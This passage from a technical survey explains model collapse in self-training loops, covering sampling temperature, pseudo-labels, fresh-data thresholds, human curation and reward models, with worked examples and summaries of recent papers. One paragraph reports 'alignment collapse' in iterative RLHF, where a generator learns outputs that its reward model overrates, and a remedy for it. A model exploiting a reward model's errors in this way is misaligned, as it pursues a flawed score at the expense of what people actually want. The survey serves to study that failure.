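With an exact fit and unlimited data, the formula predicts that distributions become more concentrated when T is below 1 and flatter when T is above 1. Srivastava (2026) tested this in *Richness Is Not Evenness* with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. He trained the model on its own text for nine rounds at each of several temperatures, then measured every version using the same sampler. At T = 0.7, the vocabulary shrank by 95% and the most common words became more dominant. At T = 1.25, the vocabulary grew and the most common words became less dominant.

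The switch happened close to T = 1, but the exact temperature depended on the measure. The most common word began to lose its dominance at about T = 0.93, while the vocabulary stopped shrinking only at about T = 1.035. At T = 1, the vocabulary fell by 43% even though the share of the word "the" dropped from 4.9% to 1.8%. Finite samples can make a model lose rare words at any temperature, but the temperature map alone does not explain why the most common words became less frequent.

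Top-p sampling, which cuts off unlikely words, sharpens the output even at T = 1. With a cut-off of 80%, the vocabulary in Srivastava's work shrank by 95%. Top-p sampling is also nonlinear, because the words it removes depend on the current distribution.

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) studied a milder cut-off of 95%. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions in each round and trained it on its answers. In the standard loop, the entropy of the answers fell by 60% over four rounds. Training a model on exact samples from its own distribution gives an expected update of zero, so any steady sharpening must come from elsewhere in the procedure.

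Truncation reinforces itself, because as the model sharpens, the likeliest token more often has a probability of at least 95%, and the cut-off then removes all the others. This happened at 73% of steps at the start and 90% after five rounds. But most of the sharpening came from training on each answer twice, which pulls the model towards that one answer. With exact sampling and a single pass, the entropy stayed flat, although Sumit and colleagues ran that version only once. In the standard loop, the model became more confident while its accuracy on a multiple-choice test hardly changed (57.3% before and 56.7% after), so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the sharpening.

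Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, compared ways of generating the training text for GPT-2 and a newer small model, SmolLM2, restarting each round from the original pretrained model. After nine rounds at T = 0.9, a measure of diversity had fallen by about 70% for both models, whereas sampling at T = 1 slightly raised it. Predictions of human text worsened most under beam search, which looks for the most probable whole text, and greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word. Shumailov and colleagues, whose 2024 paper made model collapse widely known, used beam search, so their experiment combined the effects of recursion and very strong sharpening.

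### Hard labels and confirmation bias

As T goes to zero, a single round moves all the probability to the most probable output. A classifier does this when it gives each unlabelled example its most probable class as a hard label, called a pseudo-label, and trains on those labels.

Hard labels can preserve a mistake that soft labels would correct. In the six-point example of self-distillation, averaging moved the mislabelled point from −1 to −0.12 in the first round and above zero in the second. Rounding every prediction to +1 or −1 after each round instead restores the original labels exactly, so the mistake remains. Rounding also prevents the later failure in which the whole positive cluster changed sign.

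In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call it confirmation bias when a network fits its own wrong pseudo-labels. They reduced it by blending pairs of images, along with their labels, and by including a minimum number of truly labelled examples in every training batch. The second remedy works like a share of fresh data.

Recent language models can also train on majority votes, which are hard labels. The model answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards answers that match it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can then reinforce itself. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on difficult competition problems, and almost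 all of its labels were wrong. The share of the most common answer approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), a chart-reading model also became more confident in its wrong answers after such training, especially on scatter plots.

But a wrong majority does not always persist. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites a run that raised the accuracy of majority answers on 500 mathematics problems from 66.4% to 85.2%. In its own runs, wrong majorities on held-out problems turned right about three times as often as resampling alone would explain. Under the temperature map, a wrong majority cannot turn right if each question has its own distribution. In a network, though, the questions share parameters, and a question's own training signal accounted for less than 1% of the change in its answers.

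### Sharpened data in a growing pool

Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, analyse what happens when old data stay in the pool. The model generates outputs at temperature T, the developer adds them to the pool, and the next model fits the whole pool up to a small error. The pool's distribution m then moves towards the sharpened distribution τ(m) by ever smaller steps:

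m(k+1) = m(k) + (τ(m(k)) − m(k) + noise)/(k+1),

where k is the number of outputs in the pool.

For T below 1, the loop provably approaches a state in which only a few outputs have much probability, unless it starts too close to uniform. If the fit is perfect, a single output ends up with all the probability from almost every starting distribution. For T above 1, the outputs approach equal probabilities, although some may remain near zero. The loop loses the original distribution in both cases. At T = 1, the pool drifts by a limited amount if the fitting errors average out, as in the Pólya urn.

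Marchi and colleagues stress that any temperature other than 1, however close, has this effect. They conclude that the web will eventually become useless for training unless someone preserves a copy from before generative models. The speed of this decline depends strongly on the temperature. When two outputs are nearly tied in a large pool, one's lead over the other grows in proportion to k^(1/T − 1).

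| Temperature | Replacement: rounds for a small lead to grow tenfold | Accumulation: factor by which the pool must grow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 215 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 1 billion |
| 0.95 | 45 | 10¹⁹ |

Under replacement, a 60/40 split reaches 92/8 in five rounds at T = 0.7. Under accumulation, even at this temperature, the pool must grow about 130-fold first. At T = 0.9 or above, accumulation makes the limit irrelevant in practice for outputs that start with nearly equal probabilities.

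Sampling noise does not prevent one output from taking over. Sidorova (2018), in *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback*, analyses the case of two outputs, with batches that may grow from round to round. Under mild conditions on the batch sizes, one output ends up with all but a negligible share of the pool for any T below 1. If the batches stay the same size, or grow only in proportion to the pool, the other output eventually stops appearing. At T = 1, neither happens, whatever the batch sizes.

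The winner may take a long time to emerge. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2009) shows that in a large pool, an output with a 52% share will almost certainly never fall back to 51%. But if the pool starts small, the probability that the trailing output still has, say, a 40% share when the pool reaches n outputs falls only in proportion to n^(1 − 1/T). At T = 0.7, n has to grow 215-fold to cut this probability by a factor of ten.

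### Fresh data and two possible limits

Now let a share α of each round's data be fresh, and suppose that the real data split 50/50 between A and B. If x is A's share in the current model and s(x) is its share after sharpening, the next model gives A the share

α/2 + (1 − α)s(x).

A 50/50 model is a fixed point. Near it, sharpening multiplies one option's small lead by 1/T, and mixing in a fraction α of fresh balanced data multiplies it by 1 − α. The lead therefore shrinks only if (1 − α)/T is below 1, that is, if α exceeds 1 − T. At T = 0.7, more than 30% of the data must be fresh for the model to stay balanced.

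With α = 0.2, each round makes a small lead 14% larger, and the loop settles at about 81/19 or 19/81, depending on which output started ahead.

| Fresh-data share α at T = 0.7 | Where the loop settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100/0 or 0/100 |
| 0.1 | 93/7 or 7/93 |
| 0.2 | 81/19 or 19/81 |
| 0.25 | 72/28 or 28/72 |
| above 0.3 | 50/50 |

A linear loop with fresh data converges to the same limit from every start, because each round multiplies the distance between two loops by at most 1 − α. Sharpening can also multiply that distance by up to 1/T. With two outputs, a single limit is therefore guaranteed for all real data only when α exceeds 1 − T.

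If the real data are uneven enough, the loop can have a single limit even below the threshold, but that limit exaggerates the imbalance. With real data split 60/40, T = 0.7 and α = 0.2, every start leads to about 87/13. A loop that starts at 20/80 takes more than 40 rounds to reach 45/55, and when A's share is around 32%, it rises by only a third of a percentage point per round. An observer could easily mistake this slow stretch for a second limit.

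### How much fresh data many outputs need

In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) look for a sufficient amount of human data when there are n outputs. They express this amount as μ, the number of human examples per synthetic example, so α is μ/(1 + μ). Earlier work measured errors by Euclidean distance, which becomes misleading when n is large. If two models spread their probability evenly over opposite halves of the outputs, they share no outputs, but the Euclidean distance between them is only 2/√n.

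The 2026 paper uses the Fisher–Rao distance, the angle whose cosine is Σ √(pᵢqᵢ). For these two models, this distance is 90 degrees for every n. If μ is large enough, the loop approaches a region around one fixed point, whose size depends on the training errors. Without training errors, the theorem's condition amounts to μ above 2/(Tab), where a is the smallest probability in the human data and b is the smallest at the fixed point.

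This condition is far stricter than necessary. For two balanced outputs at T = 0.7, it requires μ above 11.4, or 92% human data, although 30% is enough. For 50,000 equally common outputs, about the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, it requires about seven billion human examples for each synthetic one. The theorem shows that enough human data prevents collapse, but with a vocabulary that large, meeting its condition would mean using almost no synthetic data.

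When there are many outputs, the threshold 1 − T is instead too low, because it only ensures that the balanced state survives small disturbances. With the same 50,000 equally common outputs, T = 0.7 and half of each round's data fresh, an output that reaches four times its true share (0.008% instead of 0.002%) keeps growing until it has about 49.5% of the probability. It stays there because sharpening raises that share to 99% of the synthetic half. A state dominated by one output exists up to a fresh-data share of about 93%, while the balanced state needs only 30% to withstand small disturbances. Undoing a collapse can therefore take much more fresh data than preventing one.

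### A transition matrix sharpened row by row

The temperature map can also act on a stochastic matrix. In its ten-state experiment, described in the first section, *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* treats sampling below T = 1 as sharpening every row of the next-token matrix. This makes the update from one round's matrix to the next nonlinear.

The experimenters sampled at T = 0.7, kept all the data and ran 5,000 rounds with ten random seeds. The absolute values of the second to fifth eigenvalues drifted towards 1. The paper's explanation is that repeated sharpening leaves each row with a single 1, so every state has one fixed successor. Any path through such a matrix ends in a cycle, and a cycle of length L contributes L eigenvalues on the unit circle. The gap between 1 and the absolute value of the second eigenvalue therefore closes.

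This argument has an exception. The states outside the cycles contribute only zeros, and a cycle of length one contributes only the eigenvalue 1. If every state eventually leads to the same absorbing state, the second eigenvalue goes to zero and the gap becomes as wide as possible. The gap closes only if there are several closed cycles or a single cycle longer than one state. Three two-state matrices, sharpened at T = 0.7 with a perfect fit and no old data, show the possibilities:

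| Rows at the start | Where each state leads in the limit | Second eigenvalue at the start | After 5 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4), (0.4, 0.6) | to itself | 0.20 | 0.84 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.6), (0.6, 0.4) | to the other state | −0.20 | −0.84 | −1 |
| (0.8, 0.2), (0.6, 0.4) | both to the first state | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the third case, the eigenvalue rises to 0.25 in round two and then falls, so an early rise cannot be used to predict the kind of limit. This case is also the worst collapse of the three, since the model ends up generating one symbol from any start, but looking for a narrowing gap would not detect it.

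The exception, in which all states lead to one absorbing state, is uncommon in a random matrix. If each row's largest entry is equally likely to be in any of n columns, the exception has probability 1/n, or 10% for ten states. The measured drift therefore fits the argument. Text may be different, because many contexts can lead to the same very common token or to the end of the text.

The paper tests a remedy called Dreaming Learning, which adds a term to the training objective. During training, the model generates extra symbols at a temperature above 1 and learns from them alongside the pool. The higher temperature flattens each row, which keeps small probabilities from vanishing. With a dreaming temperature of 1.5 and a weight of 0.8 on the extra term, the eigenvalues stayed flat for 5,000 rounds, and the error in the stationary distribution was more than a hundred times smaller than without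 dreaming.

These settings help when one of two symbols disappears from the pool, because a model that minimises the combined objective still gives that symbol a probability of about 6%. But they also distort a correct 80/20 split, which the model learns as 74/26. This pull towards uniformity is consistent with the measured eigenvalues, which settled below their true values.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a recurrent network, an older kind of language model, trained on three novels. Its validation loss, which measures errors in predicting unseen text, rose by 0.0087 per round at T = 0.7 and by 0.000096 at T = 1, about 90 times more slowly. Accumulation was therefore clearly harmful at T = 0.7 but nearly harmless at T = 1. With a dreaming temperature of 3, the loss stayed flat at both sampling temperatures.

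When the synthetic text was sampled at T = 0.8, dreaming slowed GPT-2's decline but did not stop it. After 15 rounds, perplexity on Wikipedia text was about 1,960 without dreaming and 980 with it. A perplexity of 980 means that predicting the next token is as hard as guessing among 980 equally likely tokens, so both models had become very poor at predicting the text. The experimenters chose the dreaming temperature of 1.1 and the weight of 0.5 after trying only part of the possible range, because each run took a lot of compute. Better settings may exist, but generating the extra text already roughly doubles the compute needed for generation at each step.

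## Selecting among outputs: loops with curation or a reward

Sharpening raises the probability of whatever is already common, whereas selection raises the probability of outputs that people prefer, or that a program standing in for them scores higher. For example, the image generator Midjourney shows a user four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset collects only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from people's choices.

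*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which the current model generates K candidates, a person picks one, and the next model trains on many such picks. Every output x has a reward r(x), which measures how much people like it, and the person picks each candidate with a probability proportional to its weight w(x) = e^r(x). A candidate with weight 1.1 therefore beats one with weight 1 in 52% of comparisons. The analysis assumes that the rewards never change and that the next model reproduces the distribution of the picks exactly.

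### Selection as the power of a diagonal matrix

If K is very large, output i makes up a share pᵢ of the candidates, so the person picks it with probability pᵢwᵢ / Σ pⱼwⱼ. One round multiplies each probability by its weight and rescales the results to sum to one. Biologists use this rule, a form of the replicator equation, to describe natural selection.

Let D be the matrix with the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. We can postpone the rescaling to the last round, so

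p(t) = p(0)Dᵗ / s(t),

where s(t) is the sum of the entries of p(0)Dᵗ. This is a matrix power, but D is not stochastic, because its rows sum to the weights instead of to one. No fixed stochastic matrix describes the loop either, for the same reason as with the squaring rule.

Suppose output A has weight 1.1, all other outputs have weight 1, and A starts with a share of 1%. Its odds start at 1/99 and grow by 10% per round, so A reaches one half when 1.1ᵗ = 99, after about 48 rounds. Its share is 2.6% after ten rounds and 99% after 96. As with sharpening, two loops can move apart. If A starts with 1% in one loop and 0.01% in the other, the total variation distance between them grows from 0.01 to 0.49 in 48 rounds.

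For finite K, the new probability of x is its old probability multiplied by K and by the average chance that x wins against K − 1 other candidates from the same model. That chance is at most 1, so the probability can grow by at most a factor of K per round, and a small K limits how fast an output can spread. In the example, A takes about 98 rounds to reach a probability of one half if K is 2, and about 65 if K is 4.

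### Why the same loop improves outputs and loses variety

With unlimited K, the average weight after a round is Σ pᵢwᵢ² / Σ pᵢwᵢ. This exceeds the old average by the variance of the weights divided by the old average. For finite K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the gain is at least (K − 1)/K times the variance divided by the largest weight. The loop therefore improves only while its outputs differ in reward, and improving eventually removes those differences. In the example, the average weight rises by 0.0001 in the first round and by 0.0024 when A has half the probability, and then the gains shrink towards zero.

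Ferbach and colleagues also prove that if the starting model gives the best-liked outputs positive probability, the loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to those outputs and rescaled. For example, if three types of story start with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and have weights 1, 1.1 and 1.1, the limit is (0, 0.75, 0.25). This limit has the highest average reward possible with outputs the first model could produce. But plain stories, the first type, have disappeared although people liked them only slightly less, and any better story that the first model could not produce is still missing.

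With finite datasets, chance can also remove the best output before selection makes it common. If an output with a 10% advantage occurs once in a large dataset, the number of its copies in the next round is roughly a Poisson variable with mean 1.1. Its probability of surviving in the long run is only about 18%, compared with about 98% if it occurs 20 times.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory with an image generator trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, which are evenly divided among ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 by the selection rule and retrained the generator on them. When the reward was five times a separate image classifier's probability for "airplane", the outputs collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds.

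In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top predicted class. The average reward rose steadily, but the class shares became increasingly unequal because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. When two thirds of the training data were real, the shares stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose and then levelled off.

### Four regimes

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend the theory to people whose tastes vary. They add random noise to the reward of each candidate, so an output's weight becomes an average over that noise. They also let a share α of each round's training data come from an unchanging reference distribution, which can be real data or the outputs of the starting model. Their results, which are purely theoretical, fall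 into four regimes:

| | No reference data | Reference share α |
|---|---|---|
| Finite K | Converges to the best-liked outputs, but small changes in the reward can change the limit completely | One limit, stable under small changes in the reward, if α is above (K − 1)/K; unknown below |
| Unlimited K | Same | One limit with an explicit formula, for any α above zero if the best-liked outputs have positive probability in the reference data; also stable under a slightly stronger condition |

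The loop without reference data is unstable because its limit depends only on which weight is largest. If A has weight 1.1 and B has 1.099, the loop ends with only A, but raising B's weight to 1.101 makes it end with only B. The total variation distance between the two limits is 1. Zhao and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small change in the reward can have this effect if some outputs have nearly as high a reward as the best.

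They conclude that reference data are essential for stability. This is true in the limit, but the loop may take very long to get there. With weights this close, if A and B start with equal shares, one of them needs about 5,000 rounds to reach 99%. Over a few dozen rounds, a tiny error in the reward changes the distribution only slightly.

### Finite K with reference data

To see how reference data help when K is finite, compare two loops whose current models are a distance D apart. We can draw their candidates in pairs, one from each model, so that the two members of a pair differ with probability D. The probability that any of the K pairs differs is then at most KD. If none differs, the person makes the same pick in both loops, so the distributions of the picks are at most KD apart. Mixing in reference data multiplies this distance by 1 − α. One round therefore multiplies the distance between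 the models by at most K(1 − α), which is below one exactly when α is above (K − 1)/K.

Above this threshold, the loop has one fixed point and approaches it geometrically from any starting point. The threshold is 50% for two candidates, 75% for four and 90% for ten. In the linear recursion with fresh data, any positive α is enough for convergence. Ferbach and colleagues had shown only that the loop stays within a bounded distance of the reference distribution above the same threshold, not that it converges.

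Zhao and colleagues also bound the effect of errors in the reward. If the errors change no reward by more than η, they change the model in any round by at most ηρ/(4(1 − ρ)), where ρ = K(1 − α). With two candidates, 90% reference data and η = 0.1, the bound is about 0.006.

It is not known in general whether the loop converges below the threshold, but the true requirement is probably weaker because the proof ignores the rewards. With only two outputs, any positive α is enough if the reference data contain both. The preferred output's share in the next round is then an increasing, concave function of its current share. This function starts above zero and ends below one, so it equals the current share at exactly one point, and the loop moves steadily towards that point.

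### Unlimited K and the Hilbert metric

For unlimited K, the bound K(1 − α) is useless, and the total variation distance between two loops can grow. Suppose A again has a 10% advantage, A makes up 1% of the reference data, and α = 0.05. If A makes up 0.1% of one loop's outputs and 0.2% of the other's, the distance between them grows by about 4.5% in the next round.

Fortunately, the update is again linear except for the rescaling. Let R be the stochastic matrix that leaves an output unchanged with probability 1 − α and otherwise replaces it with a random draw from the reference data. Then

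p(t) = p(0)(DR)ᵗ / s(t),

where s(t) again makes the entries sum to one. If the number of outputs is finite and the reference data contain all of them, every entry of DR is positive. The Perron–Frobenius theorem also holds for positive matrices that are not stochastic. The matrix DR therefore has one positive eigenvector up to scale, and the rescaled powers converge to it from every start. Its eigenvalue c is the average weight in the limit, and the limit is

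p*(x) = α p_ref(x) / (1 − (1 − α)w(x)/c),

where p_ref is the reference distribution. The formula shows how reference data hold back the favoured output in the example:

| Reference share α | Share of A in the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 6.2% |
| 0.05 | 46% |
| 0.01 | 89% |
| 0 | 100% |

The share rises sharply once α falls below about 9%, where (1 − α) × 1.1 exceeds one and A can grow even without the reference data. Selection slows convergence. At α = 0.1, the second eigenvalue of DR is 0.978 times the first, so the error halves about every 31 rounds, compared with every 6.6 rounds or fewer in the linear recursion.

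The Hilbert projective metric explains why the powers converge even though the total variation distance can grow. The Hilbert distance between two distributions u and v is log(M/m), where M and m are the largest and smallest values of u(x)/v(x). Rescaling u or v does not change this distance, so we can ignore the division by s(t). Selection does not change it either, because selection multiplies u(x) and v(x) by the same weight. Only mixing with reference data changes it, by bringing the ratios closer together. In the example with 0.1% and 0.2% of A, the Hilbert distance falls from 0.69 to 0.52 in the same round that the total variation distance grows.

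Zhao and colleagues need this metric because they allow infinitely many outputs, and the theorem for finite matrices does not cover that case. They use nonlinear Perron–Frobenius theory, which extends the theorem to other maps that preserve order and scale with their input. They prove that the Hilbert distance to the limit never increases and converges to zero, which implies convergence in total variation, but they give no rate. The proof requires weights bounded away from zero and a starting model that is everywhere at most a fixed multiple of the reference distribution. If the most preferred outputs have zero probability in the reference data, α may also have to exceed a positive threshold.

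The method does not carry over to finite K, where an output's chance of winning depends on which few other outputs it is compared with, so the round is not a fixed matrix followed by rescaling. As Zhao and colleagues point out, this leaves an odd gap, because the proven requirement on α approaches 100% as K grows, yet almost any α is enough when K is unlimited.

### People who disagree

The noise in this model is independent for every candidate, so it cannot represent one person who always prefers cats and another who always prefers dogs. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study a loop in which a share φ of the people follow a different reward, perhaps because a competitor pays them to. With unlimited K, the two groups' multipliers are averaged:

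p(t+1)(x) = p(t)(x) × [(1 − φ)w(x)/W + φ v(x)/V].

Here v(x) is the weight that the second group gives to x, and W and V are the average weights under the current model. The average of w cannot fall if w and v have a positive or zero covariance across the model's outputs, but it may fall if the covariance is negative. Mixing in real data does not by itself restore the guarantee.

A small group with strong preferences can outweigh a large one with weak preferences. Suppose 80% of people give A weight 1.1 and B weight 1, while the other 20% give A weight 1 and B weight 2. A then loses share in any mixture of the two and eventually disappears.

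Disagreement among people can also preserve variety. If half of them give A twice the weight of B and the other half do the reverse, the share of whichever output is rare grows by 25% per round (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25). The loop then settles at equal shares without any real data. Collapse onto the best-liked output therefore depends on people sharing one reward or differing only by random noise.

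A similar complication arises when two models train on each other's selected outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that more selection for one model can then lower that model's own long-run reward. In the paper's illustrative example, the loop would never settle at its fixed point, because one exchange between the two models multiplies some deviations from that point by −1.64. But the effect is possible in loops that do settle. Suppose selection raises a text model's accuracy by one unit and lowers its level of detail by two. If a second model trains on these texts and passes back 0.9 units of lost accuracy for every unit of lost detail, the first model ends up 0.8 units less accurate. In the paper's simulation, with 24 parameters per model, more selection for one model reduced the other's reward when the coupling was strong.

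### Rewards that change with the model

Developers often replace the person with a reward model, which they train to predict people's choices and retrain on the latest outputs. Even if people's preferences stay fixed, the weights change from round to round. The loop is then memoryless only if the state includes both the generator and the reward model.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a failure they call alignment collapse, in which the generator learns to produce outputs that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those outputs can reinforce the error. Their remedy lowers an output's score if the reward model currently overrates it and raises the score if the model underrates it.

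The experiment ran for 500 rounds with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. In each round, the language model wrote eight answers to a prompt, the reward model picked one, and the language model trained on it. A frozen copy of the language model supplied the preferences that the reward model had to learn. Another model compared the final versions trained with and without the correction on 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Excluding ties, it preferred the corrected version in 63% of comparisons, or 55% when the correction used estimates of the reward model's errors instead of direct measurements. The correction helped, but a comparison of final versions cannot show whether the uncorrected loop got worse over the 500 rounds.

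People's preferences may also change as they see more of a model's outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes each output by a list of features and people's preferences by a list of the same length. The reward is how well the two lists match. After each round, preferences move a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the model's outputs.

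Without real data, every output now has a possible end state in which the model produces only that output and people have come to prefer its features. If no other output has the same features, that end state is stable, so the model and people's preferences will end there if they start close enough to it. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in".

Two outputs with no features in common show how this happens. If preferences adjust fully in each round, they match the model's current mix, so the more common output has the higher reward. Its odds grow each round by a factor of e^(τ(2x − 1)), where x is its share and τ measures how strongly reward affects choice. With τ = 1 and unlimited K, a 60% share becomes 65%, then 71%. The other output would have won if it had started ahead, whereas with a fixed reward the same output would win from any starting mixture.

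As with sharpening, enough real data restores a single limit. If the real data are split equally, a linear approximation shows that the 50/50 state is stable only if α is above τ/(2 + τ), for any β. This threshold is 33% for τ = 1 and 71% for τ = 5.

Wei and colleagues prove in general that the loop has a single limit if the synthetic share is small enough, but for τ = 5, the value in their main experiments, their condition allows fewer than one synthetic example in ten billion. Even when people choose almost at random, it requires more than five sixths of the data to be real.

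In the experiments, an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 ran for 20 rounds, with 5,000 of 10,000 images selected in each round. The share of airplanes rose from about 10% to above 95% when people initially preferred airplanes, and cats became the dominant class when they initially preferred cats. With 90% real data, the class shares stayed close to equal under either initial preference.

These results fit the theory but hardly test its new part. Preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's outputs per round, or at most 18% over 20 rounds. Two different fixed rewards would also have produced two different winners. A better test would start two loops with the same preferences and different models, and let the preferences change quickly.

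The choice of real data also mattered in the experiments. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the outputs. Evenly mixed real data did not achieve this at a share of 50%, but a mix chosen to favour those classes did at 33%.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models the same feedback for beliefs instead of tastes. People and a language model all estimate an unknown number. In each round, people add the model's estimate to their own evidence, and the model combines everyone's estimates. Neither side accounts for the fact that it is counting its own earlier evidence again. A non-negative trust matrix, which need not be stochastic, describes how confidence passes between them. If its largest eigenvalue is above one, repeated evidence outweighs new evidence, and everyone becomes certain of a false value. With 100 users, this happens if people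 and the model each give the other's confidence more than a tenth of its stated weight.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for such feedback in logs of real conversations with GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped after some new versions came out and stayed lower, but in some cases it rose over time. The drops are consistent with the feedback, but changes in who used the models, or what they used them for, could also have caused them.

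## Fitting a neural network: when the rule depends on the current model

A single stochastic matrix describes a loop only if each round treats an output the same way whatever else the model produces. Neural networks need not meet this condition, because all their outputs depend on the same parameters. A network may reproduce a rare type of story well if its training set contains a thousand examples, but blend it into a common type if there are only ten. With unlimited data, the general form of a round is therefore

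p(t+1) = p(t)P(p(t)),

where P(p) is a stochastic matrix that can change with the current distribution p. Sharpening and selection are cases where we know the formula for the round. For a trained network we usually don't, so we need conditions that hold for any rule of this form.

### When one limit attracts every start

Let δ be the largest contraction factor among the matrices P(p). Let s be the sensitivity of the rule, meaning that if two distributions are a distance D apart, the corresponding rows of their matrices are at most sD apart. If the matrix is fixed, s = 0.

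If δ + s is below one, the loop has exactly one fixed point and approaches it from every start. To prove this, take two loops at p and q, a distance D apart, and split the difference between them after one round:

pP(p) − qP(q) = (p − q)P(p) + q(P(p) − P(q)).

The size of (p − q)P(p) is at most δD, because both distributions go through the same matrix. The size of q(P(p) − P(q)) is at most sD, because it is a weighted average of the differences between corresponding rows of P(p) and P(q). One round therefore multiplies the distance by at most r = δ + s.

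As with a fixed matrix, we can then show that the loop converges to some π by comparing it with its own later rounds. Because one round multiplies distances by at most r, π = πP(π), and π is the only fixed point.

Butkovsky (2013), in *On ergodic properties of nonlinear Markov chains and stochastic McKean-Vlasov equations*, proves a version with a stricter contraction factor, which also compares rows of matrices that belong to different distributions. If this factor and the sensitivity add up to exactly one, the loop still converges, but the guaranteed rate is only 1/(st) after t rounds. If they add up to more than one, the loop can have several fixed points or never settle, as his examples show. *On rate of convergence estimates for homogeneous discrete-time nonlinear Markov chains* (2021) shows that a loop can fail the condition for one round but still converge because it meets a similar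 condition for two rounds.

Fresh data also help when P depends on the training mix. If a share α of every training set is fresh, each round multiplies the distance by at most (1 − α)(δ + s). Any positive α was enough in a linear loop, but if s is 0.25 and the matrices do not contract at all (δ = 1), this bound guarantees that the distance shrinks only when α is above 20%.

The same argument works for a model's parameters. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies models whose predictions change the data they later train on, as when a traffic forecast changes the routes drivers take. According to a 2023 review with the same main title, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model when the data shift by at most ε per unit of change in the parameters and ε is below γ/β. Here γ is the least curvature of the training loss, and β measures how strongly the loss's gradient reacts to the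 data. Retraining moves the parameters by at most β/γ per unit of shift in the data, so a full round multiplies the difference between two sets of parameters by at most εβ/γ.

The curvature assumption is the doubtful one for neural networks, because their loss has many minima and flat directions. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that retraining can diverge if any one of the assumptions behind such results fails.

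### Cycles and several limits

If there are finitely many outputs and the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but the loop need not approach one.

Suppose a developer wants equal shares of A and B and reweights each training set to remove A's surplus. The network overcorrects, moving A's share by 2.5 times the surplus in the opposite direction, though the share always stays between 5% and 95%. A 55% share becomes 42.5%, because the surplus of 5 points turns into a deficit of 7.5. The next shares are about 61%, 33%, 75%, 12% and 95%, after which the loop alternates between 5% and 95%.

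We can write each round as a matrix with two identical rows, both equal to the next distribution. Each matrix has only positive entries, and if it stayed fixed, the loop would settle in one round. The cycle comes entirely from changes in the matrix between rounds, since δ is 0 and s is 1.5.

If the share changed by exactly twice the surplus, A and B would swap shares every round, as in one of Butkovsky's examples. A fixed matrix that turns every A into B and every B into A has the same effect, so a cycle alone does not rule out a linear loop. The growing swings do rule it out, because a stochastic matrix never increases the distance between two distributions.

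The loop can also have several fixed points. Sharpening at T = 0.7 with 20% fresh data gave two stable limits, 81/19 and 19/81. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) analyses a loop with several models that predict the same outcome and jointly influence it. The models converge if they update slowly enough, but updating too quickly can make the system unstable and even chaotic, so that it settles neither on a point nor on a repeating cycle.

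### Close to a fixed point

Even if the matrix depends on the distribution, a smooth rule is nearly linear close to a fixed point p\*. Let e(t) be the difference between the current distribution and p\*. Then e(t+1) ≈ e(t)J, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of the rule's derivatives at p\*. After t rounds, the difference is about e(0)Jᵗ, so powers of a matrix again describe the loop near p\*.

J is usually not the stochastic matrix P(p\*). It also contains the effect of the change in the rule when the distribution moves. In the over-correcting loop, the Jacobian at equal shares is

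| | to A | to B |
|---|---|---|
| from A | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| from B | 1.25 | −0.25 |

The rows still sum to one, but two entries are negative, so they cannot be probabilities. The eigenvalues are 1 and −1.5. Only the second matters, because the shares must add up to one. It makes small imbalances alternate in sign and grow. If we describe the model by its parameters instead of its output shares, the rows can sum to any value.

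If all the eigenvalues that matter are below one in absolute value, every start close enough to the fixed point converges to it, and the largest absolute value gives the long-run rate. If any of them exceeds one in absolute value, some nearby starts move away. The eigenvalues do not determine how close a start must be to converge. Differences from the fixed point can also grow temporarily before they shrink. If J has rows (0.5, 3) and (0, 0.5), both eigenvalues are 0.5, but a difference of (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 3) after one round. A model can therefore get worse for several rounds even though the loop is stable.

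### Enough real data and a good first model

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, apply this method to generative models. In each round, the developer keeps the same n real examples, adds λn samples from the current model and fits the next model by maximum likelihood. Real examples make up 1/(1 + λ) of the training data.

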